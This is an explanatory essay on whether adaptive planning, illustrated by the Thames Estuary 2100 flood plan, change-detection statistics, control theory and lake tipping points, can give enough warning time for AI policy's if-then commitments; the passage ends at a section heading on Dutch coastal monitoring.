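# Whether adaptive planning can react in time when AI harms are sudden or irreversible

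## What adaptive planning is and what it assumes about time

Adaptive planning is a method for making long-term decisions when nobody can forecast future conditions. Planners choose a few initial actions, monitor agreed indicators, and switch to later actions, prepared in advance, when the indicators show they are needed. Water engineers in Britain and the Netherlands developed much of the procedure because they build things that must last a century without knowing future sea levels. People who work on AI policy have since begun to borrow it. Whether it suits AI depends largely on how early the indicators change and whether acting at that point still helps.

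Adaptive planning is meant for deep uncertainty, which planners define as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model of the system, or the value of the outcomes. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* gives a similar definition and extends it to decisions made over time in interaction with the system, which cannot be considered independently. The flood risk of a river mouth in 2100 is deeply uncertain because people dispute future emissions, the behaviour of ice sheets, and how much a salt marsh is worth compared with a housing estate. A roulette wheel is uncertain, but not deeply, since everyone accepts the same odds.

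The older approach is called "predict then act". Planners choose a best forecast and look for the plan that does best if it comes true. Most passenger forecasts for the Channel Tunnel, for instance, ignored competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried less traffic than forecast. A more careful planner looks for a fixed plan that gives tolerable results in most plausible futures, which helps only if the actual future falls within that range. Under "monitor and adapt", planners expect to be wrong somewhere, so they concentrate on noticing errors early and having responses ready.

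### The ten steps, on the Thames

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out one influential version in ten steps. It combines an existing approach that maps possible sequences of action with another, now usually called Dynamic Adaptive Planning, that adds safeguards and a monitoring system to a basic plan. The paper's test case was a lake in the Dutch Rhine delta. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, for defending London against tidal flooding, is easier to follow and has been in use for years. It is slightly older than the ten steps and its engineers used some different terms, but its parts correspond to those of the ten-step version.

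In steps one and two, planners describe the system, its main uncertainties and what would count as success, then test the existing arrangements against a range of futures to see where they fall short. On the Thames, success means holding flood risk at the required level, which could be made harder by higher seas, larger river flows, ageing walls and new building on the floodplain. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages tidal flood risk there, reports in *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) that the plan used a working estimate of 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 and could be adapted to a rise of 2.7 metres.

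Next they collect possible actions and work out up to what point each would work (steps three and four). Instead of forecasting how high the sea will be in 2080, Haasnoot and colleagues ask how high it would have to be before a given wall no longer did its job. They call this condition an "adaptation tipping point" and use scenarios to estimate when it might be reached. That date, the action's "sell-by date", only has to be roughly right, such as fifty years on average, with forty as the earliest and sixty as the latest. In the Dutch case, new model results moved the estimate for existing policy from about thirty years to about fifty. The error was large by most standards, but it did no harm because the plan's first actions were modest anyway.

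In steps five and six, planners chain the actions into pathways, so that a new action takes over when the previous one reaches its limit. They draw the pathways like a metro map, with transfer stations where planners can switch from one to another, and pick two to four preferred routes because people with different values will prefer different ones. For the Thames Barrier, the row of movable gates that closes the river against storm tides, *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists four later options: an improved Barrier, the Barrier combined with flood storage, a new barrier, or a barrier with locks, which could close on ordinary high tides while still letting boats through.

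In steps seven and eight, planners design safeguards and monitoring and write the plan, which separates actions to take now, actions to take now only to keep a later option open, and actions that can wait. In steps nine and ten, they carry out the first actions and begin monitoring. In the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the first phase of the Thames timetable lasts until 2035 and is mainly for maintaining the walls and planning their upgrades. The upgrades follow between 2035 and 2050. A Barrier option must be chosen by 2040 and in place by 2070. The agency monitors its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten.

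### Signposts, signals, triggers and thresholds

A signpost is an indicator that planners monitor to judge whether the plan still works, such as mean sea level or the number of times the Thames Barrier closes each year. A threshold is the condition beyond which the present plan fails or serious harm follows. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, put the threshold for Barrier closures at seventy a year because more would compromise the Barrier's reliability. Higher walls upriver would reduce the number of closures, since the gates could then stay open on smaller tides, but walls take years to plan and build. Work on them therefore has to begin at a lower number of closures, called the trigger. A signal is an earlier reading, perhaps of an accelerating rise in sea level at Southend, that indicates the trigger is approaching.

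Ramsbottom and Reeder use "decision point" for what others would call a trigger. They find it by projecting when the signpost will reach the threshold and counting back the time needed for planning and construction, plus an allowance for uncertainty. The trigger therefore has to sit well short of the threshold. Auckland Council makes the same distinction in its climate adaptation guidance. When flooding becomes more frequent than an agreed trigger, the council takes additional or different actions to avoid reaching the threshold at which damage occurs. A planner who waited for the seventieth closure would have mistaken the threshold for the trigger, and London would have an unreliable Barrier during the years of construction.

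Triggers are not the only protection in the method. Dynamic Adaptive Planning also includes supporting actions that planners take at the outset.

- Mitigating actions reduce harm that the plan is likely to do. If Dutch engineers raise the level of the IJsselmeer, the lake in the study by Haasnoot and colleagues, they will drown shallow water that many species need, and they can build new shallows and islands to make up for it.
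- Hedging actions guard against harm that may or may not come. Ramsbottom and Reeder suggest giving a new flood defence foundations that would bear a taller one, when nobody yet knows how tall it will have to be.
- Seizing actions take up an opportunity that is likely to arise. A sluice needs maintenance sooner or later, and engineers can use the occasion to build one that copes with a wider range of lake levels.
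- Shaping actions change the outside conditions on which success depends. A government can subsidise crops that tolerate salt or drought, so that farmers draw less water from the lake.

The boundaries between these kinds of action are not sharp (Haasnoot and colleagues themselves classify the islands as corrections). Planners take other actions only when a trigger is reached. The most drastic of these is reassessment, in which planners start over because the plan's assumptions have failed.

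### The two assumptions about time

Adaptive planning makes two assumptions about time. The first is that the signal comes early enough. The warning time, which runs from the signal to the threshold, has to be longer than the reaction time, in which people confirm the signal, decide, act and wait for the action to take effect. Otherwise, even a well-prepared response is little use. The second assumption is that correction is still possible when people act. This fails if the harm is already permanent by the time anyone can detect it, however good the monitoring is.

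Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that most actions take time to work, so planners have to start them before they are needed. Some changes are also hard to detect. Peak river flows vary so much from year to year that a short run of measurements may not show whether floods are getting worse. Changes in sea level are easier to detect because they are gradual.

Planning for sea-level rise usually meets both assumptions, largely because planners track a slow change and can correct the defences. A storm floods a city suddenly, but the odds that a storm will overtop the walls rise slowly, and planners track those odds. Nobody expects to lower the sea within the life of the plan, but engineers can raise an embankment a second time or build another barrier. If they start somewhat too early, the loss is mostly money.

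The Thames plan has time to adjust because the threat develops slowly, more than because its planners are especially good at estimating reaction times. After the floods of 1953, Britain took thirty years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and its associated defences. The current plan has already needed large revisions. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the deadline for raising the upriver defences moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the Barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040. The agency also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downriver upgrades from five years to between ten and fifteen. Those upgrades are still due by 2040, so even without counting construction time, planning has to start between 2025 and 2030, rather than in 2035 as the old estimate would have allowed.

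Ownership may be part of the problem. The Environment Agency owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences, as the chair of the Thames Estuary Advisory Group pointed out when the agency announced the updated plan, so other landowners have to act as well. Planners can cope with a reaction time that doubles or triples when they discover the error seventeen years before the deadline, but the plan would have failed if they had discovered it only five years before.

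Ramsbottom and Reeder warn that even on the coast, monitoring may not show changes until it is too late to respond properly. They advise planners to keep close links with the scientists who predict climate change, so a method meant to rely less on prediction still needs it. Nobody has followed an adaptive plan of this kind through its full century. Haasnoot and colleagues tried theirs on a simplified version of the Dutch problem, using expert judgement where they had no suitable model. They concede that following one plan without a rival to compare it with cannot prove a planning method, though they cite other studies in its favour. The case for the method on the coast is good, but it is based on sound reasoning and the early part of a few long plans.

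### Collingridge's dilemma

Adaptive planning is harder for a technology than for a coastline, because society keeps building around the technology it may later want to change. *The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes the problem. While a technology is young, people can still change it fairly cheaply, but they don't know its effects well enough to say what to change or to justify the cost. By the time the effects are clear, firms, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Haasnoot and colleagues, who count Collingridge among the forerunners of adaptive planning, summarise his remedy as preferring decisions that can be corrected, monitoring effects extensively, and staying flexible. But the remedy requires a period when people know enough to act and can still change the technology without great expense. For a given technology,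 that period may be short or may not exist.

### How the method entered AI policy

AI policy has mostly adopted adaptive planning without calling it that. Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, to look for dangerous abilities such as helping to make a weapon or break into computer systems. Some tie the results to if-then commitments, which are advance promises to take a stated protective measure if a model reaches a stated capability. In the terms used for the Thames plan, the evaluation result is the signpost and the stated capability is the trigger. The threshold is the point at which the model could do serious harm despite the safeguards already in place.

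*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, brings the planning literature itself to AI governance researchers. It introduces simulation models they can use to search for policies that hold up under many different assumptions. Others have called for AI strategies with reassessment triggers, which are stated conditions under which planners must reopen the whole strategy and not just adjust it. These approaches are appealing because experts on AI disagree about the probabilities, the right models and the value of the outcomes all at once. But AI's signposts are harder to read than the level of the Thames, which nobody can keep secret. A company or a government can have strong reasons to hide how far its systems have come, so outside planners may get their first signal only when they already need to act.

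## How much warning a plan needs

Planners can estimate the warning time and the reaction time separately, then compare them to check roughly in advance whether a signal will leave enough time to react.

### The parts of reaction time

Reaction time has five parts: detection, confirmation, decision, implementation and effect. The first months of COVID-19 illustrate all five. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, modelled the outbreak as a control problem with delays. Detection was slow because doctors mostly tested people only after serious symptoms appeared, days after they had become infectious, and laboratories could take a week or more to report. A government then had to satisfy itself that the rise was real (confirmation), agree on a lockdown (decision) and enforce it (implementation). Even after that, new reported cases kept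 growing for as many days as the testing lag, and the number of people still ill, which determined the need for hospital beds, peaked much later (effect).

Written out in full, the condition on warning time is:

warning time ≥ detection + confirmation + decision + implementation + effect

The time available to respond starts running when the signpost reaches the signal value, even if no one has checked it yet. If planners check a signpost every five years, as on the Thames, detection alone can take up to five years, which is tolerable for a river wall due in 2050.

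Warning time and reaction time both vary, so comparing their averages can mislead. Suppose the average warning is 24 months and the average reaction takes 20. If the two vary independently and are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of six months, the reaction comes too late in about one case out of three. Planners therefore have to check whether a slow reaction would fit within a short warning.

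### Where the trigger has to sit

When a quantity rises steadily, the trigger is easy to set. If the sea rises 10 millimetres a year and a new wall takes thirty years to plan and build, work has to start when the sea is 30 centimetres below the threshold. If the wall turns out to take sixty years, the margin doubles to 60 centimetres.

Exponential growth is less forgiving. A quantity with doubling time d grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) during a reaction time R. For it to be no higher than the threshold when the countermeasure takes effect, it must start no higher than the threshold divided by that factor:

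trigger ≤ threshold × 2^(−R/d)

The table gives the highest safe trigger, as a share of the threshold, for three reaction times and three doubling times.

| Reaction time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 49% |
| 12 months | 30% (about 1/3) | 12.5% (1/8) | 5.8% (about 1/17) |
| 24 months | 9.3% (about 1/11) | 1.6% (1/64) | 0.34% (about 1/290) |

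The three doubling times are estimates for one measure of AI progress, tracked by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that AI systems can complete in half of their attempts. The doubling times are only an illustration here, because a system that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and nobody knows where on this scale a threshold for serious harm would lie. But suppose it lay at tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. With a reaction time of two years, the trigger would have to be set at about 15 hours for the slowest doubling time, two and a half hours for the middle one and 33 minutes for the fastest. Many people would find it hard to justify drastic action over a system that can do half an hour's work.

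If a quantity doubles every four months and the reaction takes one year, the trigger has to be set at 1/8 of the threshold. Doubling the reaction time squares that fraction, so a two-year reaction lowers the trigger to 1/64. The Thames planners could absorb a large error in their estimate of how long planning takes, but the same proportional error would ruin a plan for something that doubles every few months.

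An error about the threshold also matters, though less than one might expect. If serious harm begins at a tenth of the level planners assumed, they lose a little over three doublings of warning. At a four-month doubling time, that is about 13 months, more than half the time in a plan that allows for 24.

Casella's epidemic has the same structure. In a model he fitted by hand to reported cases, active cases peaked at 8 times their level on the day the lockdown began in Italy, and 10 times in France. If a country has 4,000 intensive care beds and 4% of active cases need one (his figure for Italy), the beds run out at 100,000 active cases. With a factor of 8, the lockdown has to begin by 12,500 active cases, when seven out of eight beds are still free. Casella suspected that politicians without training in modelling would miss the size of this factor and be "caught by surprise once it is too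 late to act".

Part of that factor arose because patients recovered slowly, so active cases kept rising after new infections had begun to fall. The formula above omits this because it assumes growth stops as soon as the countermeasure takes effect. If growth only tapers off, the trigger has to be even lower.

### When growth accelerates

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. A simple equation for accelerating growth is

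dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

where x is the quantity, k sets the pace and e is a small number. With e at zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. With e above zero, every doubling takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2^(−e), and the time left until the curve runs off to infinity is 1/(e·k·x^e). Nothing real grows to infinity, so the equation must stop applying somewhere, but any threshold that the quantity reaches while it does apply comes sooner than that.

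Suppose planners need 24 months to put a countermeasure into effect. They have observed a doubling time of four months, so they follow the table and set the trigger at 1/64 of the threshold. The first doubling after the trigger takes four months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (e is then about 0.15). The quantity reaches the threshold in less than 19 months instead of 24, and by the time the countermeasure takes effect, the quantity is about six and a half times the threshold. On this curve, the trigger should have been at about 1/144 of the threshold.

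The planners would have had little chance of noticing the acceleration in time. The second doubling takes 3.6 months instead of four, a difference of about twelve days, which ordinary measurement noise could easily hide. By the time the acceleration is obvious, most of the warning time has passed. Growth can also slow down, in which case a trigger based on the old trend comes too early and leads to unnecessary or premature action.

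### The price of an early trigger

Lower triggers give more warning, but they also cause more false alarms, because readings vary for many reasons and a small real change is hard to tell from chance variation. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. Readings arrive one at a time, their pattern may change at an unknown moment, and someone has to decide when to declare that it has.

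The standard procedure is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each new reading, the analyst divides its likelihood after the change by its likelihood before the change, then adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score that never goes below zero. Before the change, the logarithm is negative on average, so the score stays near zero. After the change, it is positive on average, so the score climbs, and the analyst sounds the alarm when the score reaches a chosen height h.

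A higher h makes false alarms rarer. As *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h readings (here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.72). But the score also takes longer to climb to a higher h after a real change. The average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

where γ is the average number of readings before a false alarm and I measures how much evidence each reading carries, on average, once the change has happened. (Its full name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two patterns.) *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same expression as a lower bound for any procedure when false alarms are very rare, so a cleverer method will not get around it. CUSUM is in fact the best available on this score: according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative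 Sum Algorithm* (2019), it achieves the optimal trade-off between the time to a false alarm and the worst-case delay.

Making false alarms rarer delays detection more when the change is faint. For a signpost read once a month with bell-curve noise, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 months to the delay if the change shifts the average by one standard deviation, and more than 18 months if it shifts the average by half that. Something that doubles every four months grows more than twofold during the shorter added delay and about twenty-four-fold during the longer one. Planners who insist on few false alarms from a faint signal can therefore lose all the warning time they gained by setting a low trigger.

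The theory also makes the favourable assumption that the analyst knows what the readings look like before and after the change, which nobody does under deep uncertainty. However, the examples treat the change as a single step, whereas a growing danger usually produces a stronger signal over time. The stronger signal shortens the wait for certainty, but the added certainty comes when less time remains.

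### How coastal planners choose the values

Coastal planners have worked through this trade-off with real data. In 2018, researchers in New Zealand proposed defining the signal, the trigger and the threshold by the same measure, the number of floods of a given height within ten years. The threshold was five storm tides in ten years at a height that now has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The trigger and the signal were also five in ten years, but at lower heights, which today have annual chances of 5% and 18% respectively. Small floods become frequent before large ones do, so counting the small ones gives planners warning of the large ones.

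They then combined tide records from six New Zealand sites with projections of sea-level rise. The middle estimates for when the ten-year period would start were 2030 for the signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the threshold. That leaves eleven years between trigger and threshold, and on the Thames planning alone can take that long. The ranges around these dates also overlap. The researchers had high confidence (80%) that the signal would come before the threshold, but only medium confidence (50%) that the trigger would. They found it hard to choose a value that would almost certainly be reached before the threshold, but not decades before. They recommended adding social and economic indicators to the physical ones.

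The New Zealand values did not transfer well to other coasts. At Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, storms add little to the tide, so a rare flood is barely higher than a common one, and a small rise in sea level makes rare floods common. With those values, the signals at both sites were already occurring, which left too little time before the threshold. To separate the three stages, the researchers had to define the threshold there by a rarer tide or a larger number of floods. A signpost that works very well in one place can be nearly useless where the same danger develops more abruptly.

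In *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019) test a trigger before anyone has to rely on it. They distinguish four outcomes. If the plan needs to change, planners either get the signal (timely adaptation) or don't (missed adaptation). If it doesn't need to change, they either act anyway (regretful action) or correctly leave it alone. They use a model to calculate the probability of each error at every possible trigger value. A higher trigger reduces regretful action but increases missed adaptation. A good signpost has a range of trigger values at which both errors are unlikely, but with a poor one, moving the trigger only exchanges one error for the other.

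As a test case, Raso and colleagues examined a plan for the Afsluitdijk, the 32-kilometre dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the Wadden Sea. Dutch standards require the dam to withstand all but a 1-in-10,000-year event. Under the plan, engineers would raise it around 2050 if the yearly chance of failure exceeded 1 in 5,000. If the chance fell below 1 in 12,000, they could remove part of the outer core and make room for nature.

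One candidate signpost, the rate of sea-level rise averaged over ten years, detected a faster-rising sea with very little error. But it could hardly detect fiercer storms, which can endanger the dam just as much. The second candidate, the highest water level of each year averaged over twenty years, detected both dangers. Raso and colleagues added up the expected costs of acting needlessly and of failing to act, and found that the total was lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on which danger was growing.

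Planners could not reliably use the same signpost to detect a fall in risk to 1 in 12,000, whatever trigger value they chose. That level is much closer to the dam's original standard than 1 in 5,000 is. Adding data from four neighbouring stations helped, though a noticeable risk of error remained. When no signpost is good enough, Raso and colleagues recommend building fixed, robust measures into the plan instead of relying on adaptation. They also regard the choice of trigger as partly political, because the people who would pay for an unnecessary dam are not always those who would drown if the dam were inadequate.

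This test checks whether planners would recognise the tipping point once the system had reached it, but barely addresses how long they would then need to respond. That omission is acceptable for the Afsluitdijk, since a dam with a 1-in-5,000 chance of failing each year will probably stand long enough to be raised. A faster danger would require the same test much earlier on the curve, where the readings differ less from normal and both kinds of error are more likely.

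### Steering a process that keeps growing

Some plans require repeated correction. A government might tighten restrictions when a danger grows and relax them when it recedes, based on measurements that are always somewhat out of date. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, gives a limit on how old those measurements can be.

Let a process grow at rate a, so that its doubling time is 0.69/a, and let a controller push back in proportion to how far the process has moved from its target, with a total delay of T. In symbols,

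dx/dt = a·x(t) − g·x(t−T)

where x is the distance from the target and g is the strength of the correction. If g is smaller than a, growth wins. If g is too large, the controller keeps pushing against an error that it has already corrected, overshoots, and produces wider and wider swings. Between the two is a range of strengths that work. The range narrows as the delay grows, and it closes completely when a times T reaches 1. Simple proportional feedback can therefore stabilise the process only if the delay is shorter than 1/a, or about 1.44 doubling times. That comes to ten months for something that doubles every seven months, and less than six for something that doubles every four. Nesimioglu and Soylemez, in *All-stabilizing proportional controllers for first-order bi-proper systems with time delay*, also find a maximum allowable delay for unstable processes of a related kind.

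A controller that also responds to the speed of change can roughly double the limit in theory, but in practice engineers stay far below it. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture that control engineers still use in teaching, explains why with the example of a broomstick balanced on the hand. Almost anyone can balance a long stick because it falls slowly, but the task becomes much harder below about a foot and a half, because a short stick falls faster than human nerves and muscles can follow. The difficulty depends on the speed of the fall compared with the speed of the whole control loop, and no method of calculation changes that.

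Stein's rule of thumb for aircraft is that the control loop should be able to respond at least ten times as fast as the instability grows. The X-29, an experimental plane with forward-swept wings, had a ratio of less than seven because its frame flexed and its computers' sampling rate was limited. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the normal safety margins, and the plane flew only after its sponsors relaxed them. The rule can be converted, crudely, into a limit on delay by treating the loop's speed as one divided by the delay. The longest acceptable delay is then about a seventh of the doubling time, or two and a half weeks for a process that doubles every four months.

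A controller's strength is also limited. If the strongest available correction is U, the controller can't hold back a process that has grown beyond U/a, because the process then grows faster than any correction can reduce it. With a delay of T, the correction has to begin before the process reaches 2^(−T/d) times that level. This is the trigger formula with the limit of control in place of the threshold.

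Stein's example is the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power because more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. In the final seconds the control system inserted all the rods available to it at full speed, but they were too few and too slow. Stein's estimate of the growth rate implies that power was doubling in less than half a second. Yet he argues that an automatic shutdown would have been in time if the operators had not switched off the safety circuits earlier that night.

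The analogy with public policy fails in several ways. The equation describes small, continuous corrections around a target, while governments act in large steps at irregular intervals. A social process may also stop growing when people stop paying for it. A controller with an accurate model can respond to where the process will be instead of where it was, so in principle it can tolerate much longer delays. However, planners facing deep uncertainty don't have an accurate model.

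The most important exception is a full stop, because a government that halts a process for good cannot overshoot and only has to start early enough. Casella draws this distinction for epidemics. Under suppression, a government imposes drastic measures as soon as cases reach a set number, which could work if the measures were early and strong enough. Under mitigation, it continually adjusts restrictions to keep the epidemic at a level that hospitals can bear. This could fail because of the combined effects of delay, unstable growth and uncertainty about what each restriction achieved. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) uses a different epidemic model and also finds that control becomes unstable when the feedback delay is too long compared with the time a person stays infectious. A government with slow institutions may therefore be able to stop a fast-growing danger even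 if it could never hold that danger at a chosen level.

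## What lakes and coasts show about adapting near a threshold

Stopping a danger in time helps only if the damaged system then recovers. Ecologists have studied this most closely in lakes. Phosphorus from fertiliser and sewage feeds algae, and above a certain level it turns a clear lake murky. The lake may stay murky even after the pollution stops. This case, usually called the lake problem, has become a standard test for methods of managing irreversible change.

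### Why a lake may not recover

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, modelled a lake with a single equation:

dP/dt = L − s·P + r·P^q / (m^q + P^q)

P is the phosphorus in the water and L is the yearly input from outside, which people can control. Each year a share s of the phosphorus in the water flows out or sinks into the mud. The last term is phosphorus that returns from the mud. Its maximum rate is r, it reaches half that rate when P equals m, and q sets how abruptly it increases as P rises.

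In a clear lake, the mud keeps most of the phosphorus that sinks into it. But when algae multiply, die and rot, they use up the oxygen near the bottom, and mud without oxygen releases phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Cutting the amount of phosphorus that enters the lake doesn't directly affect this loop.

Carpenter and colleagues sorted lakes by how they respond to cuts in pollution. Reversible lakes recover at once and in proportion to the cut, hysteretic lakes recover only after extreme cuts that last for a time, and irreversible lakes do not recover through cuts alone. In a simple version of the equation, with q at 2, the class depends on the ratio s·m/r, which compares the lake's losses with its recycling. Lakes above about 0.65 are reversible, and those between 0.5 and 0.65 are hysteretic. At 0.52, for example, inputs have to fall by nearly three quarters from the level at which the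 lake tipped. Below 0.5, the lake stays murky even with no inputs, and managers have to try something else, such as treating the mud.

Shagawa Lake in Minnesota was slow to recover from phosphorus pollution. A new sewage works cut the phosphorus entering the lake by 80% in 1973, but the lake was still short of oxygen in 1981 because its mud kept releasing phosphorus, as Meyers records in an online database of ecological thresholds. Farm soil can store phosphorus too. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, Carpenter says the condition of lakes like Wisconsin's Lake Mendota is not reversible without substantial changes in how people manage the soil.

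The equation also shows that a lake can cross the threshold before it reaches the point of no return. In a lake with a ratio of 0.4, where phosphorus is measured in units of m and the mud returns at most one unit a year, the clear state disappears once yearly inputs exceed 0.042, when the phosphorus level is about 0.22. Managers can still save the lake by stopping all inputs, as long as the level is below 0.5. Above that, the mud releases phosphorus faster than the lake loses it, and the level climbs to 2 even if all inputs stop.

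If inputs stay at 0.05, about a fifth too high, the lake takes some sixteen years to go from 0.22 to the point of no return at 0.5. A town that can stop its pollution overnight can wait nearly that long. A town that needs twenty years to phase out its pollution succeeds if it starts at 0.30, a little over eight years in, but fails if it starts at 0.32, about a year and a half later. At 0.32 the lake is less than halfway to the point of no return, so the town would probably think it still had time.

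### Fast levers and slow levers

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, asked whether warning indicators would give managers enough time to prevent such a shift. They simulated a lake fishery with two stable states, one dominated by large predatory fish and the other by smaller fish that eat the predators' young. People could push the lake into the second state by catching too many predators, or by building houses along the shore and clearing trees that would have fallen into the water and sheltered young fish.

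Managers can restrict fishing quickly, but they can't restore fallen trees until new ones have grown. *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (Environmental Research Web, 2009) describes a simulation in which cutting fishing still worked ten years after the ecosystem had begun to shift, while restoring the shore had to start at least 45 years before the shift. The ecosystem and the indicators were the same in both cases, so the difference of more than half a century came from the action managers chose.

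A late cut in fishing can still work because the fish populations take time to respond after they pass the tipping point. Lade and Gross (2012), in *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, call this "bifurcation delay" and also find it in a model of a different population. The sixteen-year grace period in the lake example is the same delay. Planners can't count on it being long, because its length depends on how far the pressure has gone past the tipping point.

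The indicators were less helpful than the delay. Biggs and colleagues found that they rose strongly only once the shift had started. Fishing limits could still work then if managers acted at once, but it was far too late for measures involving trees. They recommended that researchers look for critical indicator levels at which to act, instead of trying to detect changes in the indicators. They also wanted governments to act on warnings faster.

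### Critical slowing down

Most such indicators rely on critical slowing down, in which a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. The effects of these disturbances accumulate, so measurements of the system vary more, and each one resembles the one before it more closely (statisticians call this autocorrelation). Because the same mathematics applies to many systems, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, suggested that generic signals might warn of tipping points in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate, even where prediction is extremely difficult.

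In the lake with a ratio of 0.4, recovery from small disturbances slows as inputs approach the tipping level, but most of the slowing happens very close to it. A small disturbance takes five years to shrink to about a third of its size when inputs are at 72% of the tipping level, eight and a half years at 90%, and 33 years when inputs are within 1% of the tipping level.

The warning signal is also hard to measure in time. Between 72% and 90% of the tipping level, the correlation between one year's reading and the next rises from 0.82 to 0.89. With fifty years of readings, the standard error of that correlation is 0.06 to 0.08, so the rise could easily be chance. Sampling every week instead of every year would hardly help, because the information comes from watching the lake recover from many disturbances, and each recovery takes years. Lade and Gross had a similar problem when they applied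 the variance indicator to yearly data from the Biggs fishery model. The variance rose only during or after the shift. They got a clearer and earlier signal from the same amount of data by adding what ecologists already knew about the fishery's structure.

Some shifts give no such warning, however good the data are. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews the conditions under which the method applies, including earlier work by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings on where the indicators should and should not work. The method assumes that a slow pressure gradually wears down the system's stability. If random disturbances push a stable system past the threshold, its recovery doesn't slow beforehand, so the indicators aren't expected to rise. A single large shock, such as a marine heatwave that bleaches a reef, also comes without warning. So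 does a change in conditions that is too fast for the system to follow, even if the system would have stayed stable had the same change happened slowly.

False alarms are also possible. More variable weather makes the readings more variable without bringing the lake closer to tipping, and a new measuring instrument can do the same. In some systems the fluctuations shrink before a shift, so a manager who watches only for a rise would miss the warning.

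The method has had some success outside simulations. *Spatial early warning signals discerned from prey fish behavior* describes a whole-lake experiment in which the number of prey fish fell by more than 80%, and changes in where the fish gathered gave a warning more than a year ahead. However, the experimenters were deliberately causing a known kind of shift and looking for its signs. A year would also be enough only for a response that takes effect quickly.

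### How many years an indicator has to give

Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, estimated how much warning a lake manager needs. They used a fuller lake model that also tracks phosphorus in the soil and mud, with values estimated for Lake Mendota. Pollution came either from a factory pipe or from farmland. They let the pollution grow until the lake tipped, then reran the model with managers intervening progressively earlier. The fastest managers began at once and ended all new pollution within two years, while the slowest waited ten years and then took fifty more to halve it.

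For the factory, 30 years' warning was enough for even the slowest managers. For farmland, the fastest managers needed at least 35 years' warning and the slowest at least 70, because the soil kept leaking phosphorus long after farmers stopped adding it. By the time phosphorus recycling from the mud reached 1% of its maximum, the shift was only 22 years away, and none of the tested responses could have prevented it.

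Contamin and Ellison then tested six indicators, counting a late warning as five times as bad as a premature one. With factory pollution, the best two could detect the coming shift with a fairly low error rate up to 40 years ahead, more than the 30 that managers needed. With farm pollution, which is slower to control, the same two could do so only about five years ahead, when managers needed 35 to 70. Farm runoff varies with the weather, so more runoff also adds noise that hides the signal.

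These results may overstate how well the indicators work. The model left out measurement error, and Contamin and Ellison knew which process to look for because they could draw on decades of lake research. They advise managers without that knowledge not to wait for definitive proof of an approaching shift. Late action still has some value in their model, because the lake clears sooner if managers cut pollution soon after a shift.

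### Tying pollution to the state of the lake

An adaptive rule sets how much a town pollutes a lake each year according to the latest readings. This lets the town discharge more if the lake turns out to be robust, rather than limiting itself forever to what the most fragile lake could bear.

Contamin and Ellison tested a simple rule on simulated lakes. A new factory may increase its discharge every year until the best indicator detects recycling from the mud. The manager then holds total inputs constant at a chosen level, making the factory cut back whenever farm runoff increases. Depending on the settings, between 1% and 69% of the lakes still tipped. The rule did worse when the lake was noisier, the detector was less sensitive, or the manager allowed higher inputs after detection. Detection more than about sixty years ahead kept the risk low, but with only thirty years' notice the lake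 almost always tipped, partly because the rule stopped inputs from growing but did not necessarily reduce them.

An adaptive rule also depends on learning where the threshold is, which is hard to do while the lake is still clear. Suppose two lakes follow the Carpenter equation with the same loss-to-recycling ratio of 0.4 and differ only in how abruptly recycling switches on (q is 2 in one and 8 in the other). With inputs of 0.02, phosphorus settles at 0.058 in the gradual lake and 0.050 in the abrupt one, and a few wet years could hide that difference. Yet the gradual lake tips at inputs of 0.042, while the abrupt one tips at about 0.23. A town that wanted to know which lake it had would need to raise inputs and watch, and if it had the gradual lake, the experiment could tip it. Contamin and Ellison report the same difficulty with earlier models that update their estimates as data arrive,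 because the estimates become most reliable only after the lake has crossed the threshold.

An adaptive rule is still worth having here, because a fixed limit would be based on the same poor knowledge. But the rule needs a margin that does not depend on the readings, and the town has to choose that margin before it has evidence to justify it.

### A monitoring system for the Dutch coast

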